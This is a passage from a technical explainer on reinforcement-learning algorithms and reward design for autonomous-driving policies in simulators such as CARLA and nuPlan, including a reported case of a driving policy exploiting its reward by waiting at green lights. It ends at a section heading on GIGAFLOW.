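| Straight road | 89% / 95% | 74% / 97% | 86% / 98% |
| One turn | 34% / 89% | 12% / 59% | 16% / 90% |
| Any destination, empty streets | 14% / 86% | 3% / 40% | 2% / 84% |
| Any destination, with traffic | 7% / 83% | 2% / 38% | 2% / 82% |

A3C could follow a straight road, but it failed about two times in three when the route had a single turn. It did far worse than the imitation learner, even though it trained on about 20 times as much driving as the imitation learner's 14 hours. In traffic in the training town, A3C hit another vehicle every 0.58 km, compared with 3.26 km for imitation, and a fixed object every 0.42 km, compared with 5.38 km.

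Collisions with pedestrians were the exception. A3C drove 17.8 km for each pedestrian it hit, compared with 6.35 km for the imitation learner. The paper suggests that the large penalty for these collisions may explain the difference. But the reward formula in its supplement uses one term for all collision damage, so this explanation works only if hitting a pedestrian registered as more damage than hitting a car.

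The comparison favoured imitation in several ways. An automated driver with privileged input supplied 80% of the demonstrations, and the researchers disturbed its steering at random so that the recordings would include recoveries. They also varied the brightness, contrast and noise of the imitation learner's images and used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. A3C had neither of these protections against overfitting, which is consistent with its collapse in new weather. The simulator was also too slow for the team to run the usual search over A3C's training settings, which can take 50 trials per task.

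The implementation seems to have been sound. A copy trained in a three-dimensional maze scored 65 out of 100 after 10 million steps, while an earlier A3C needed 50 million to reach 60. Two years later, Toromanoff and colleagues' Q-learner completed every route of the hardest task in the training town, so the 2017 result shows the limits of one algorithm with little training more than the limits of reinforcement learning.

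### DDPG: following the slope of Q

A3C has to discard its data after each update, because the policy-gradient formula averages over the current policy's own driving. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, kept DQN's replay memory and removed its need for a list of actions. Their algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), has an actor μ(s; θ) that outputs one exact command instead of a bell curve. Its critic takes both the state and the command as input and estimates Q(s, a). The actor's weights then move in the direction

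∇J(θ) ≈ E[∇ₐQ(s, a) · ∇μ(s; θ)], with the first slope taken at a = μ(s; θ)

The first factor is the change in Q for a small change in the command, and the second is the change in the command for a small change in the weights. If the actor steers 3° left in a bend and Q rises by 0.5 for each further degree, the update makes it steer slightly further left next time. In effect, the actor learns to output the command with the highest Q, which DQN would have had to search for, so choosing a command while driving takes only one pass through the actor.

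The critic trains much like DQN, towards the target y = r + γQ′(s′, μ′(s′)), where the primes on Q and μ mark target networks. After every update, DDPG blends a small fraction τ of the online weights into the target weights, whereas DQN copies them all at intervals. With τ = 0.001, a typical value according to Delavari and colleagues, the target weights take about 690 updates to move halfway towards new online weights.

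DDPG's actor always outputs the same command in a given situation, so DDPG adds noise during training to make it try others. Lillicrap and colleagues used noise that drifts over time instead of jumping at each step. A car has inertia, so independent nudges to the wheel ten times a second would mostly cancel out, while a drift to one side takes the car somewhere new.

DDPG learned more than 20 simulated physics tasks with one set of training settings. On the racing simulator TORCS, it learned to complete a lap in some training runs but never learned to drive sensibly in others with the same settings. DDPG still became a common choice for driving, including on a real car.

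### TD3: distrusting the critic

DDPG overestimates action values, as DQN does, even though it has no explicit maximum over actions. Its actor is trained towards actions to which the critic assigns high values, including mistakenly high ones, and those inflated values then enter the critic's own targets. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) showed this on two simulated legged robots, where DDPG's average value estimate over 10,000 states was clearly higher than the returns the policy obtained.

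Double DQN's remedy did little here. An actor changes slowly, so the online and target critics stay too similar for one to correct the other. TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient) instead trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates:

y = r + γ min[Q₁′(s′, ã), Q₂′(s′, ã)]

If the reward is 1 and the critics value the next state and action at 20 and 23, the target uses the lower value and is 1 + 0.99 × 20 = 20.8. This target may well be too low, but Fujimoto and colleagues argue that underestimation is less harmful than overestimation. The actor favours overrated actions, which spreads their inflated values to earlier states, but it avoids underrated ones.

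TD3 also updates the actor less often than the critics, typically once for every two critic updates, so that the critics' estimates have time to settle before the actor learns from them. The command ã in the target is the target actor's command plus a little random noise that is limited to a fixed range. This noise keeps the actor from exploiting a narrow spike in Q, which can occur when the critic overrates one exact steering angle but not the angles near it. In the paper's tests, TD3 outperformed the earlier methods on all seven simulated control tasks, none of which involved traffic.

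### SAC: a bonus for staying random

In DDPG and TD3, somebody has to choose how much noise to add for exploration. Soft actor-critic (SAC) makes randomness part of the goal. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, train a bell-curve policy to maximise the reward and its own entropy together:

J(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ(rₜ + αH(π(· | sₜ)))]

H is the entropy of the policy's choices in state sₜ, and α sets how much reward a unit of entropy is worth. This entropy bonus keeps the policy trying all commands that are about equally good. When one command is far better, such as braking behind a stopped car, the reward outweighs the bonus and the bell curve narrows.

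A3C adds its entropy bonus only to the current update, but in SAC future entropy counts towards the value of a state. The usual version borrows TD3's twin critics and trains them towards

y = r + γ(min[Q₁′(s′, a′), Q₂′(s′, a′)] − α log π(a′ | s′))

where a′ is a fresh draw from the current policy. With α = 0.2, a rare draw with a density of 0.1 adds 0.46 to the value inside the brackets, and a common one with a density of 2 subtracts 0.14. Many implementations also adjust α automatically to hold the entropy near a chosen level.

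SAC is off-policy, so it can learn from old driving data, as *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) stresses. Haarnoja and colleagues report that, unlike other off-policy algorithms, SAC performs very similarly across different random seeds. The entropy bonus has a drawback for driving, though, because it rewards the car for behaviour unrelated to driving well. Delavari and colleagues report that Igoe and colleagues treated α as a learnable distribution instead of a single number, and that the resulting cars drove more steadily and less overcautiously in CARLA than cars trained with standard SAC.

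### Three algorithms on one roundabout

Chen and colleagues simplified the input before comparing Double DQN, TD3 and SAC, because they did not expect any of the three to handle raw camera images.

The policy received a picture from above, covering 40 × 40 metres, with the car near the bottom edge. It showed drivable road in grey, the planned route as a blue line, other vehicles as green boxes and the car itself as a red one. Darker boxes marked where each vehicle had been a moment earlier. The design assumes that a perception module has already located everything, so it belongs with the privileged systems.

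At 64 × 64 pixels in colour, the picture still contained 12,288 numbers. A *variational autoencoder* compressed them to 64. Its encoder network turns an image into a short list of numbers, and its decoder network rebuilds the image from that list. Training reduces the difference between the original and rebuilt images while keeping the lists close to a standard bell-curve distribution. The team trained the autoencoder on 50,000 pictures collected by a simple controller, which did not have to drive well. Unlike Toromanoff and colleagues' encoder, it needed no labels. The team then froze the encoder and used reinforcement learning to train only the layers after it. The reward consisted mainly of speed and penalties for collisions and for leaving the lane.

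Each command lasted four simulator frames. This *frame skip* cuts the number of decisions in a drive to a quarter, so fewer steps separate a reward from the actions that led to it. With ten frames per command, the car had trouble making turns.

The car had to enter a roundabout, pass two exits, leave at the next one and drive on to a goal. The first test had no other traffic. SAC reached the goal most of the time after about 100 rounds of training, while Double DQN and TD3 made slow progress beyond the second exit. The team also trained DDPG on front camera images, and that car kept turning right until it left its lane. This result is weak evidence about DDPG, since the algorithm and the input both differed from the others.

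For the main test, the team put 100 vehicles in the town, nearly half of them around the roundabout, and gave each trained policy 50 attempts. The table gives the share of attempts that got as far as each point:

| Algorithm | Entrance | First exit | Second exit | Correct exit | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 86% | 80% | 74% | 64% | 58% |
| Double DQN | 80% | 52% | 38% | 8% | 0% |
| TD3 | 88% | 74% | 2% | 0% | 0% |

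All three policies learned to enter a busy roundabout, but only SAC's could get through it. Double DQN, which chooses actions from a fixed list, reached the second exit far more often than TD3, which steers continuously, so continuous steering was not enough by itself. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to exploration. SAC adapts its own randomness, whereas they had to design TD3's noise schedule by hand. Double DQN and TD3 also had trouble in the later part of the roundabout when it was empty, which supports this explanation.

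The ranking is less certain than it appears in the table. With 50 attempts, SAC's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 71%. More importantly, the attempts tested only one trained model per algorithm. Training outcomes vary by chance, as DDPG's mixed results in TORCS showed, so another run of TD3 might have got further.

Almost all the failures were rear-end collisions with the vehicle in front, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the input. Keeping a safe distance requires knowing the other vehicle's speed, but the picture showed speed only through the fading boxes, and in some of the decoder's reconstructions the fading had almost disappeared. A plausible reason is that the autoencoder was trained to reproduce the original picture, and a few faint pixels hardly affect the match, even if they matter for braking. Because the encoder was frozen, it could not learn from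 crashes to preserve those pixels. A better algorithm would have had the same problem, but adding the speeds to the input as numbers might have fixed it.

### PPO: limiting each change

PPO returns to the bell-curve policy and the advantage. A plain policy gradient makes one update per batch of driving and then needs new data. Repeating the update on the same batch is tempting, but it can change the policy so much that the batch no longer describes how the car drives. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, made several updates workable by removing the incentive for large changes. PPO tracks the ratio

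ρₜ = π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) / π(aₜ | sₜ; θ_old)

which compares the action's probability under the new weights with its probability when the car took it. Training maximises

L(θ) = E[min(ρₜAₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aₜ)]

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearer end of that range. Here ε, often 0.2, sets the width of the range and is unrelated to random exploration.

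Suppose braking in some state turned out well, with an advantage of 2, and earlier updates on the same batch have raised its probability from 0.10 to 0.15. The ratio is 1.5. The unclipped term is 1.5 × 2 = 3, the clipped term is 1.2 × 2 = 2.4, and the objective takes the smaller, 2.4. Raising the probability further leaves the objective at 2.4, so this step no longer contributes to the policy update.

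If braking had turned out badly, with an advantage of −2, the unclipped term would be −3 and the clipped term −2.4. PPO uses the smaller, −3, which still changes with the ratio, so it keeps pushing the probability back down. The algorithm stops rewarding a change that has gone far enough in the helpful direction, but continues to correct one that went the wrong way. The clip does not strictly limit the ratio, because all steps in the batch share the same weights and updates driven by other steps can still push it outside the range.

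A round of PPO begins with several copies of the simulator running the current policy for a fixed number of steps. The algorithm computes the advantages, makes several passes over the batch in small random portions, and throws the batch away. The advantages usually come from *generalised advantage estimation*, which adds up the one-step gaps δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ) with shrinking weights:

Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

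With λ = 0 this is the one-step estimate, which relies heavily on the critic. With λ = 1 it uses all the rewards up to the end of the batch.

Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs of a million steps on each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. With ε = 0.2, the average was 0.82. Without any clip or penalty, it was −0.39, because on one task the repeated updates left the policy worse than random. Changing ε mattered much less, with averages of 0.76 at ε = 0.1 and 0.70 at ε = 0.3.

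### Why PPO became the common choice, and what it costs

PPO is better described as dominant among large recent projects, such as *CaRL*, than in the literature as a whole. Delavari and colleagues call it dominant in a review limited to papers in which a single car learns, but their table of CARLA papers lists 16 under PPO and 20 under DQN. It also lists 13 under SAC, 12 under DDPG and six under TD3, so these three off-policy methods for continuous control together have almost twice as many papers as PPO.

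PPO's appeal is mostly practical. The same objective works for continuous commands and for choices from a fixed list, and Schulman and colleagues note that implementing it takes only a few changed lines in an ordinary policy-gradient program. PPO doesn't need a replay memory to store images, and it benefits directly from running more simulators in parallel. Researchers have also used it to train reliable teachers, including Roach, a privileged expert whose driving was later copied by camera-based policies.

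PPO does not perform best on every task. Delavari and colleagues describe a comparison in which Gutierrez-Moreno and colleagues trained four algorithms to merge into traffic. TRPO had the highest success rate, 92.9%. It is PPO's more complicated predecessor and enforces an explicit limit on how far each update may move the policy. PPO had the best average score over all of training in 30 of 49 Atari games. But by the end of training, ACER, an actor-critic method with a replay memory, was ahead in 28 games and PPO in 19.

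PPO is simple, but it needs a lot of driving data. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) describes how each iteration collects a new set of driving steps. If PPO makes four passes over each batch, every step contributes to four updates before it is discarded. DDPG draws a batch from its memory after every step it drives, so with batches of 64, each step contributes to 64 updates on average. However, reusing a step more often doesn't guarantee that the policy learns more from it, and training on old data can teach the policy the wrong things.

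How much the extra data matters depends on the simulator's speed. Jaeger and colleagues' PPO run managed 87 steps a second in CARLA, a rate at which 100 million steps take 13 days. PufferDrive runs 300,000 steps a second, counting each car's steps separately, so 100 million take under six minutes. Fast simulation usually comes with larger batches, and Jaeger and colleagues found that whether PPO can use them effectively depends on the reward.

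## What should a driving policy be rewarded for?

Every algorithm described so far maximises whatever reward its designers write, so if the reward is flawed, a policy can drive badly and still earn a high return. Driving has no built-in score like an Atari game's, so the designers have to decide how many metres of progress make up for a jerky turn, a scraped bumper or an injured pedestrian.

### Sparse and shaped rewards

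A *sparse* reward is given only at important events, for example +1 for reaching the destination and −10 for a crash. It corresponds directly to the goal, but an untrained policy may crash thousands of times before it first reaches the destination, so it learns little about what to do instead. A *shaped* reward adds feedback at every step, such as a small bonus for staying near the middle of the lane. Toromanoff and colleagues' reward included a desired speed as feedback of this kind, and their car barely learned to brake without it.

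*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) describes how published reward functions handle safety and progress. The simplest safety term subtracts a fixed amount for any collision, so a scrape at walking pace is penalised as heavily as hitting a pedestrian at speed. Some designers multiply the penalty by the square of the car's speed. Others penalise danger before any contact, usually when the *time to collision* (the time until two road users would touch if neither changed course or speed) falls below a threshold. Abouelazm and colleagues recommend combining a collision penalty with a continuous measure of risk. For progress, many reward functions use speed, but this also rewards a car for driving away from its destination. Rewarding distance covered along the route avoids this.

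Reward terms added as hints can change which behaviour earns the most reward. A penalty for leaving the middle of the lane also penalises a car for giving a cyclist room. A penalty for each time step encourages progress, but when the car is waiting behind an obstacle, it can add up to more than the penalty for crashing. With a penalty of 0.1 per step, ten steps a second and no discounting, waiting more than ten seconds loses more reward than a collision penalty of 10.

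### Hints that leave the best policy unchanged

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell showed how to add hints without this side effect. The designer chooses a *potential* Φ(s), a number that roughly describes how promising a state is, and adds the following to the reward for each step from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a drive of T steps, the discounted additions are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

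Each potential in between is added once and subtracted once, so they all cancel. If Φ is zero in every state that ends an episode, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the policy does not affect the starting state. The additions therefore shift every policy's return by the same amount, so the best policy does not change.

Suppose the potential Φ is the number of metres of the route covered so far, and γ = 1. A car gains 500 points over its first 500 metres. If it then crashes, the potential drops to zero and the car loses all 500. These points make learning easier because the car is rewarded for progress immediately, but it gains nothing from them by delaying a crash. The reward in the first CARLA paper also gave one point per metre, but the car kept those points after a crash.

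Most driving rewards lack this guarantee. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined 19 publications and were confident that 13 of them used shaping. They studied ten in detail, largely by writing to the researchers. Eight of these used shaping, and none of the eight separated it from the actual goal or argued that it left the best policy unchanged.

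### Eight checks

Knox and colleagues drew eight checks from their review that a designer can apply without choosing a learning algorithm. A reward that fails any of the first four has a fault, while one that fails any of the last four needs a closer look.

| Check | Sign of trouble | Finding or example from Knox and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Hints on how to drive, without a guarantee that they do no harm | 13 of 19 publications used shaping |
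| Order of preference | A clearly worse drive earns more than a better one | In 7 of 9 rewards, crashing halfway earned more than staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | Driving earns more than parking even with an unacceptable crash rate | None of the 9 demanded safer driving than that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old |
| Loopholes | Trained policies misbehave in a way that raises their return | A racing car kept to the middle of the track instead of taking the fastest line |
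| Missing outcomes | The reward leaves out something that matters | Without a comfort term, a car may accelerate and brake harshly |
| Double counting | Two terms cover the same outcome | Penalties for collisions and for repair costs both cover the same dent |
| Trial and error | Designers adjust the reward until the trained policy looks good | All 8 teams that described their design process worked this way |
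| Incomplete description | The paper omits the discount, the step length or the rules for ending an episode | Only 1 of 10 papers described all of these and the reward |

One of the nine rewards came from a racing game, where road safety standards don't apply. Tuning a reward by trial and error fits it to one algorithm and one length of training, so a later comparison of algorithms on that reward favours the algorithm used for tuning.

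### How much risk a reward allows

For the risk-tolerance check, the designer finds the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return. Knox and colleagues worked this out for a reward that Isele and colleagues had used in 2018 to train a car to cross junctions. The car lost 0.01 for each step of 0.2 seconds and 10 for a collision, and gained 1 for getting across. Without discounting, a left turn of about 20 metres has three possible returns:

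- A successful turn takes 4 seconds, or 20 steps, and returns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.
- A crash halfway returns −10 − 0.1 = −10.1.
- Standing still until the 20-second time limit returns −1.

These are in the right order, so the reward passes the preference check. Now let p be the chance of success at which attempting the turn is worth as much as standing still:

−1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p), so p = 9.1/10.9 ≈ 0.835

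A policy that crashes on one attempt in six therefore receives the same reward as a parked car, and a slightly better policy receives more. At that rate, the car completes 0.835/0.165 ≈ 5.06 turns per crash, plus the half turn that ends in the crash. Each turn is about 20 metres, so the car collides once every 5.56 × 20 m ≈ 0.11 km.

LeTS-Drive's reward, the strictest of the nine, required 1.02 km per collision. Knox and colleagues estimate that one collision every 1.02 km is 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17, who would therefore crash about once every 2,000 km. Isele's team would have had to raise the collision penalty from 10 to about 180,000 to require 2,000 km per collision of the junction policy.

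Collision rates per kilometre are hard to compare with human averages when the task consists only of a junction, because those averages include long stretches of open road. But even if each turn counted as a kilometre of city driving, the original reward would allow a collision every 5.6 km.

The main objection to a huge crash penalty is that it could stop the car from learning to drive. Early in training almost every attempt ends in a crash, so the policy would learn to keep the car still. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it as the driving improves, though they tested neither. A large penalty for a rare event also makes returns noisy, which is one reason some researchers put a separate limit on crashes instead.

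### A collision that costs two steps

The reward that Chen and colleagues used on their roundabout shows how much can depend on a missing detail. They settled on it after trying a variety of combinations. At each step of 0.1 seconds, the car's reward was

r = r_speed − 0.5α² − 0.1, minus 10 for a collision and 1 for being more than 2 metres from the route

Here α is the steering angle in radians. The speed term equals the car's speed v in metres per second up to 5, and 10 − v above that, so it peaks at 5 m/s (18 km/h). The steering term hardly matters, since an angle of 0.2 radians (11 degrees) lowers the reward by only 0.02.

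At 5 m/s on a straight road, the car receives a reward of 4.9 per step. A collision subtracts 10, which the car would recover in just over two steps if the drive continued.

The paper does not state whether a collision ended the episode, but Knox and colleagues learned from the team that it did, as did leaving the lane, reaching the goal or running out of time after 50 seconds. A car that crashes therefore also loses all the reward it would have earned afterwards. Knox and colleagues put the route at about 125 metres, so a car halfway round still has 12.5 seconds of driving ahead. With one decision every 0.4 seconds and a discount of 0.99 per decision, the reward for that driving is about 528. Including the collision penalty of 10, a crash at that point lowers the car's return by about 538.

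Suppose the car can enter a gap in traffic now or wait a second for a safer one. Waiting lowers the return by about 14, mostly because the discount shrinks the later rewards. A crash ends the drive and lowers the return by 538, so entering now has the higher expected return if the risk of a crash is below 14/538, or 2.6%. If the drive continued after a collision, the crash would lower the return by only 10, and entering would have the higher return even if a crash were certain.

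Ending the episode at a crash gives crashing a much lower return than driving on, but still a higher one than never setting out. Without discounting, Knox and colleagues calculate a return of 1,225 for a successful drive, 601.5 for a crash halfway and −50 for standing still, so the reward fails the preference check.

### CaRL's reward

Jaeger and colleagues built the reward for *CaRL* around one quantity, progress along the route:

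rₜ = RCₜ × ∏pₜ − T

RCₜ is the percentage of the route that the car covers in step t. The *soft penalties* pₜ are numbers between 0 and 1, and ∏ means that they are all multiplied together. T is a *terminal penalty* for certain infractions that end the episode. On a 1 km training route, each metre is worth 0.1 and the whole route 100.

| Behaviour in CARLA | Soft penalty |
|---|---|
| Driving on the pavement or in an oncoming lane | 0 |
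| Leaving the lane centre, outside junctions | Falls from 1 at the centre to 0 at the lane marking |
| Speeding | Falls from 1 at the limit to 0 at 8 km/h above it |
| Being on course for a collision within a second | 0.5 for the next 500 steps |
| Breaking any of six comfort limits | Between 0.92 and 0.5 for the next 500 steps |

An episode ends if the car hits something, leaves the road, runs a red light, fails to stop at a stop sign, strays more than 30 metres from the route or stays blocked for more than 90 seconds. The penalty T is 1 for a collision or a red light and 0 for the rest, so the main punishment is losing the reward for the rest of the route.

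The reward is progress multiplied by the penalties, so a parked car earns nothing even if its passengers are comfortable. A car driving 4 km/h too fast earns 0.05 per metre instead of 0.1.

### Waiting at green lights

Jaeger and colleagues compared this design with the reward of Roach, the earlier privileged policy. Roach's reward, much like Toromanoff and colleagues', adds separate terms for matching a desired speed, position and heading. At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a stationary car earns the full speed reward at every step.

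Traffic lights in CARLA are often red for a long time and green only briefly. Some policies trained on Roach's reward therefore learned to stay put when the light turned green and wait for the next red phase, which earned a steady reward without risking a crash. This is *reward hacking*, earning reward in a way the designer did not intend. In many training runs the policy later stopped doing this, but the finished policies still slowed down as they approached a green light. In one example the car slowed from 4 to 3 m/s, then sped up to 5 m/s after passing the light. With CaRL's reward, waiting at a green light earns nothing, since a car can collect the 100 points only by moving along the route.

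The rules that compute a desired state can also be wrong. Roach's route planner changes lanes at fixed places, and its training episodes end if the car is more than 3.5 metres from the chosen lane. The car therefore cannot choose a better moment to change lanes. If another vehicle is in the way, it has to stop and wait, but Jaeger and colleagues found that it often crashed instead.

### Larger batches reverse the result

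With the usual training settings, the simple reward did worse than Roach's. The result reversed when Jaeger and colleagues raised the *mini-batch size*, the number of driving steps that PPO averages over in each update. The table gives driving scores on Longest6 v2, averaged over five training runs, with the standard deviation between runs:

| Reward | 256 steps per update | 1,024 steps per update |
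|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

With the larger batch, the policy trained on Roach's reward did not drive at all on many routes. A car standing still in the right place and facing the right way still received most of the position and heading rewards, and lost out only on the speed reward. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that the noisy updates from small batches can move a policy out of such a local optimum, and that large batches average out this noise.

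But a larger batch also means fewer updates from the same amount of driving. By the end of training the policy had begun to accelerate but could not yet steer, so it may have been learning slowly rather than permanently stuck. A longer run with Roach's reward would help distinguish the two.

### Scaling up

Large batches matter because they let many simulators run in parallel. Jaeger and colleagues ran 128 copies of CARLA and trained on 300 million steps, with 16,384 steps per update. At ten steps a second, 300 million steps is almost a year of driving. Training took a week on eight A100 graphics processors. The simulators crashed so often that training took roughly twice as long as it should have.

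The driving score rose from 31 with 10 million steps to 64 with 300 million. The smaller run scored below the 38 in the table mainly because the team had changed the input. The input now covered 78 metres ahead instead of 30 and showed the planned route only inside junctions, so the policy had to choose its own lane elsewhere. Both changes made driving harder to learn but reduced collisions with other vehicles.

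On the same routes, Roach scored 22 and Think2Drive, a model-based reinforcement learner, scored 7. PlanT, which learned by imitation, scored 62. CaRL collided with vehicles about a seventh as often as Roach did, and it hit pedestrians far less often.

The reward accounts for only part of the 42-point lead over Roach. Roach trained on 10 million steps with its original settings, and better PPO settings alone raised its score from 22 to 34. At 10 million steps, the best result with the simple reward was only 4 points above the best with Roach's reward. The simple reward probably contributed more by continuing to work as the batches grew.

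PDM-Lite, a planner with hand-written rules, still scored highest, at 73. It completed every route, while CaRL averaged 82% route completion. However, PDM-Lite gets the type and setup of each upcoming staged hazard from the simulator, and it has special rules for some hazards. No perception system could supply that information on a real street. PDM-Lite also drove more slowly, averaging 12.5 km/h against CaRL's 16.4 km/h.

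CaRL's most common failures were missing motorway exits and being hit from behind when another car ran a red light. CARLA counts these collisions as the policy's fault. Training covered only seven types of hazard and included the test towns. The policy received perfect positions, and Jaeger and colleagues did not test it on a real car. They tried only PPO, which adds up rewards over many steps, and warn that such a sparse reward may be harder to learn from with algorithms that use one-step targets, such as SAC.

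### The same reward on nuPlan

Simulations in nuPlan last 15 seconds even if the car finishes its route earlier. With progress as the only reward, a car that had arrived had no reason to avoid a crash, and the policies drove aggressively. Jaeger and colleagues therefore added a bonus for every step without a terminal infraction:

rₜ* = 0.4rₜ + 0.6 × 100/150

There are 150 steps, so a car can earn up to 60 points for surviving and 40 for progress.

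After 500 million steps, CaRL scored 91.3 on Val14 with replayed traffic and 90.6 with reactive traffic. The best earlier planner that relied on learning alone, Diffusion Planner, scored 89.6 and 82.7. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner related to the IDM, scored higher than both, at 92.8 and 92.1.

The team did better still with a different reward, which replaced the multiplied penalties for speeding, discomfort and short times to collision with added terms, weighted as in the nuPlan score. They also doubled the training to a billion steps. This version scored 93.9 and 93.1, beating PDM-Closed in both kinds of traffic. In early CARLA trials, however, a reward of this type made the policy worse. A parked car earns most of the reward, because it satisfies terms that carry 11 of the 16 units of weight. In nuPlan the car starts at the recorded human driver's speed, so training includes some driving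 before the policy can learn to stand still.

### Does a simple reward solve the problem?

CaRL's reward does not depend on a planner's desired speed or let a car collect reward endlessly at traffic lights, but its designers still had to decide how bad a crash is. On a 1 km route, a car that crashes halfway earns 50 − 1 = 49, and a car that never moves earns 0. The reward therefore fails the same preference check as most of the rewards that Knox and colleagues reviewed. Jaeger and colleagues deliberately kept the terminal penalty small, equal to the reward for ten metres of progress, so that an unskilled policy would not lose reward by starting to drive.

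The reward and the driving score have the same best policy, since a complete route without infractions earns the maximum of both. But no trained policy drives perfectly, and the driving score ranks imperfect policies no better than the reward does. Under version 2.0 of the score, covering half the route and hitting a car earns 30 points, while staying parked earns 0. In nuPlan, the survival bonus ranks parking above a crash halfway through, with 60 points against about 50. Even so, a policy that completed its route in slightly more than one drive out of five, and crashed halfway in the others, would earn more on average than a parked car.

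The choice of discount also affects how much crash risk is worth taking. For a CaRL car halfway along a 1 km route at 8 m/s, with a discount of 0.99 per tenth of a second, the rest of the route is worth about 8 points. A crash loses about 9 points, and waiting one second loses 0.76. By these numbers alone, entering a gap is worthwhile up to a crash risk of 8.5%, compared with 2.6% for Chen and colleagues' reward, mainly because CaRL's discount shrinks future rewards faster. The soft penalty for being on course for a collision makes waiting the better choice, because it halves the reward for 50 seconds and so removes about 4 points. But the penalty applies only if the simulator predicts a collision within one second.

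Some of the soft penalties are also hints on how to drive. Knox and colleagues criticised one of these hints, keeping to the lane centre, in other rewards. Jaeger and colleagues included it because the policy otherwise ignored lanes, but in nuPlan they had to allow half a metre of leeway so that the car could pass parked vehicles. The comfort limits are also a choice. In CARLA, braking is not penalised until it exceeds 20 m/s², about twice the acceleration of gravity and more than ordinary cars can manage. In nuPlan, the limit is about 4 m/s², based on human driving.

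Even route completion is a debatable measure of progress. Knox and colleagues compare a taxi that always stops halfway with one that completes half its trips and cancels the others before they start. Both average 50% progress, but most passengers would prefer the second taxi.

### Learning or pricing the reward

Designers can also learn a reward from people. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, they search for a reward under which recorded human driving would be a good choice. In *preference learning*, people compare pairs of drives and pick the better one. A common method trains a network to score each drive so that the difference between the scores predicts the choice. If two drives score 3 and 1, the predicted chance that a person picks the first is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88%.

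Knox and colleagues point out that many of these methods learn only the weights of terms a designer has already chosen, although neural networks can avoid this restriction. Verifying a learned reward is a harder problem, because nobody can do it fully without already knowing the right one, but the eight checks can catch some errors. Risk tolerance is likely to be especially hard to learn from comparisons. Almost everyone prefers a parked car to a crashed one, but that preference does not show how many safe trips would justify one crash.

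Some self-play researchers instead train one policy on many different weightings, which postpones the choice of weights until after training but doesn't remove it. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, because governments already put a price on small risks of death. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, so a one-in-a-million risk of killing someone would cost $11.60, which could be added to the cost of fuel. Other outcomes, such as frightening a passenger by braking later than expected, have no official price.

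## What does self-play at very large scale add?

In *self-play*, the policy being trained also drives the other vehicles in traffic. CaRL's policy learned among CARLA's rule-driven cars, whose driving doesn't improve during training. In self-play, the surrounding cars improve along with the policy, so the traffic changes without anyone designing new scenarios. Every car also supplies training data, so a scene with 100 cars produces 100 drives at once.

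Self-play had already worked for Go and other games. But a Go player wins by beating its copy, whereas two drivers mostly want to avoid getting in each other's way. Copies of one driving policy can therefore learn habits that work only with each other.

### One network in every car

A round of training goes as follows:

1. The simulator scatters cars over a map and gives each one a destination.
2. It lists what each car can observe, such as nearby road edges and the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles.
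3. The network processes all these lists in one batch and returns an action for each car.
4. The simulator moves the cars, checks for collisions and calculates a separate reward for each car.
5. After a set number of steps, PPO updates the network using all the cars' experience, and every car continues with the new version.

The cars share a network, but each acts only on its own observation, which leaves out the other cars' destinations. Each car is trained to increase its own reward, not the group's total.

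Self-play at this scale needs an abstract simulator like PufferDrive, which is fast because it renders no camera images. The policy therefore learns from privileged simulator state, and using it to teach a camera-based policy is a separate step.

### Cautious and aggressive drivers

If every car had the same reward, they would all drive alike, and the policy would never meet a reckless driver. The usual solution is *reward conditioning*. At the start of an episode, the simulator draws random weights w for each car's reward:

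r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

The terms cover outcomes such as reaching a goal, colliding or braking harshly. The network receives the weights w as input along with the observation o, so it learns a policy π(a | o, w) that depends on both.

Sisask and colleagues used a collision penalty of C(1 + 0.1v), where v is the car's speed in metres per second and C is a random weight between 0 and 1. Reaching a waypoint earned 0.25. At 10 m/s, a car with C = 1 loses 2 points in a collision, the reward for eight waypoints. A car with C = 0.1 loses only 0.2, so it gains overall if forcing its way through gets it to one more waypoint. A collision also ended the drive for cars with C of at least 0.5. One network thus learns to brake when C is high but risk a collision when it is low.

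Each car observes its own weights but not those of other cars, so it cannot tell in advance whether the driver ahead is reckless. After training, an engineer can choose a driving style by setting the weights. Distelzweig and colleagues made aggressive, normal and cautious traffic from a single network by changing ten weights.

The Tartu team checked whether the weights changed the driving. Pairs in which both cars had C below 0.1 made up 1% of all pairs but 8% of collisions. In 49% of collisions, one of the cars had C below 0.1, although only about a fifth of pairs include such a car. The penalty for leaving the road had less effect. Cars with a very low weight on this penalty left the road more often, but above 0.25 the weight made no difference.

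### How GIGAFLOW trains

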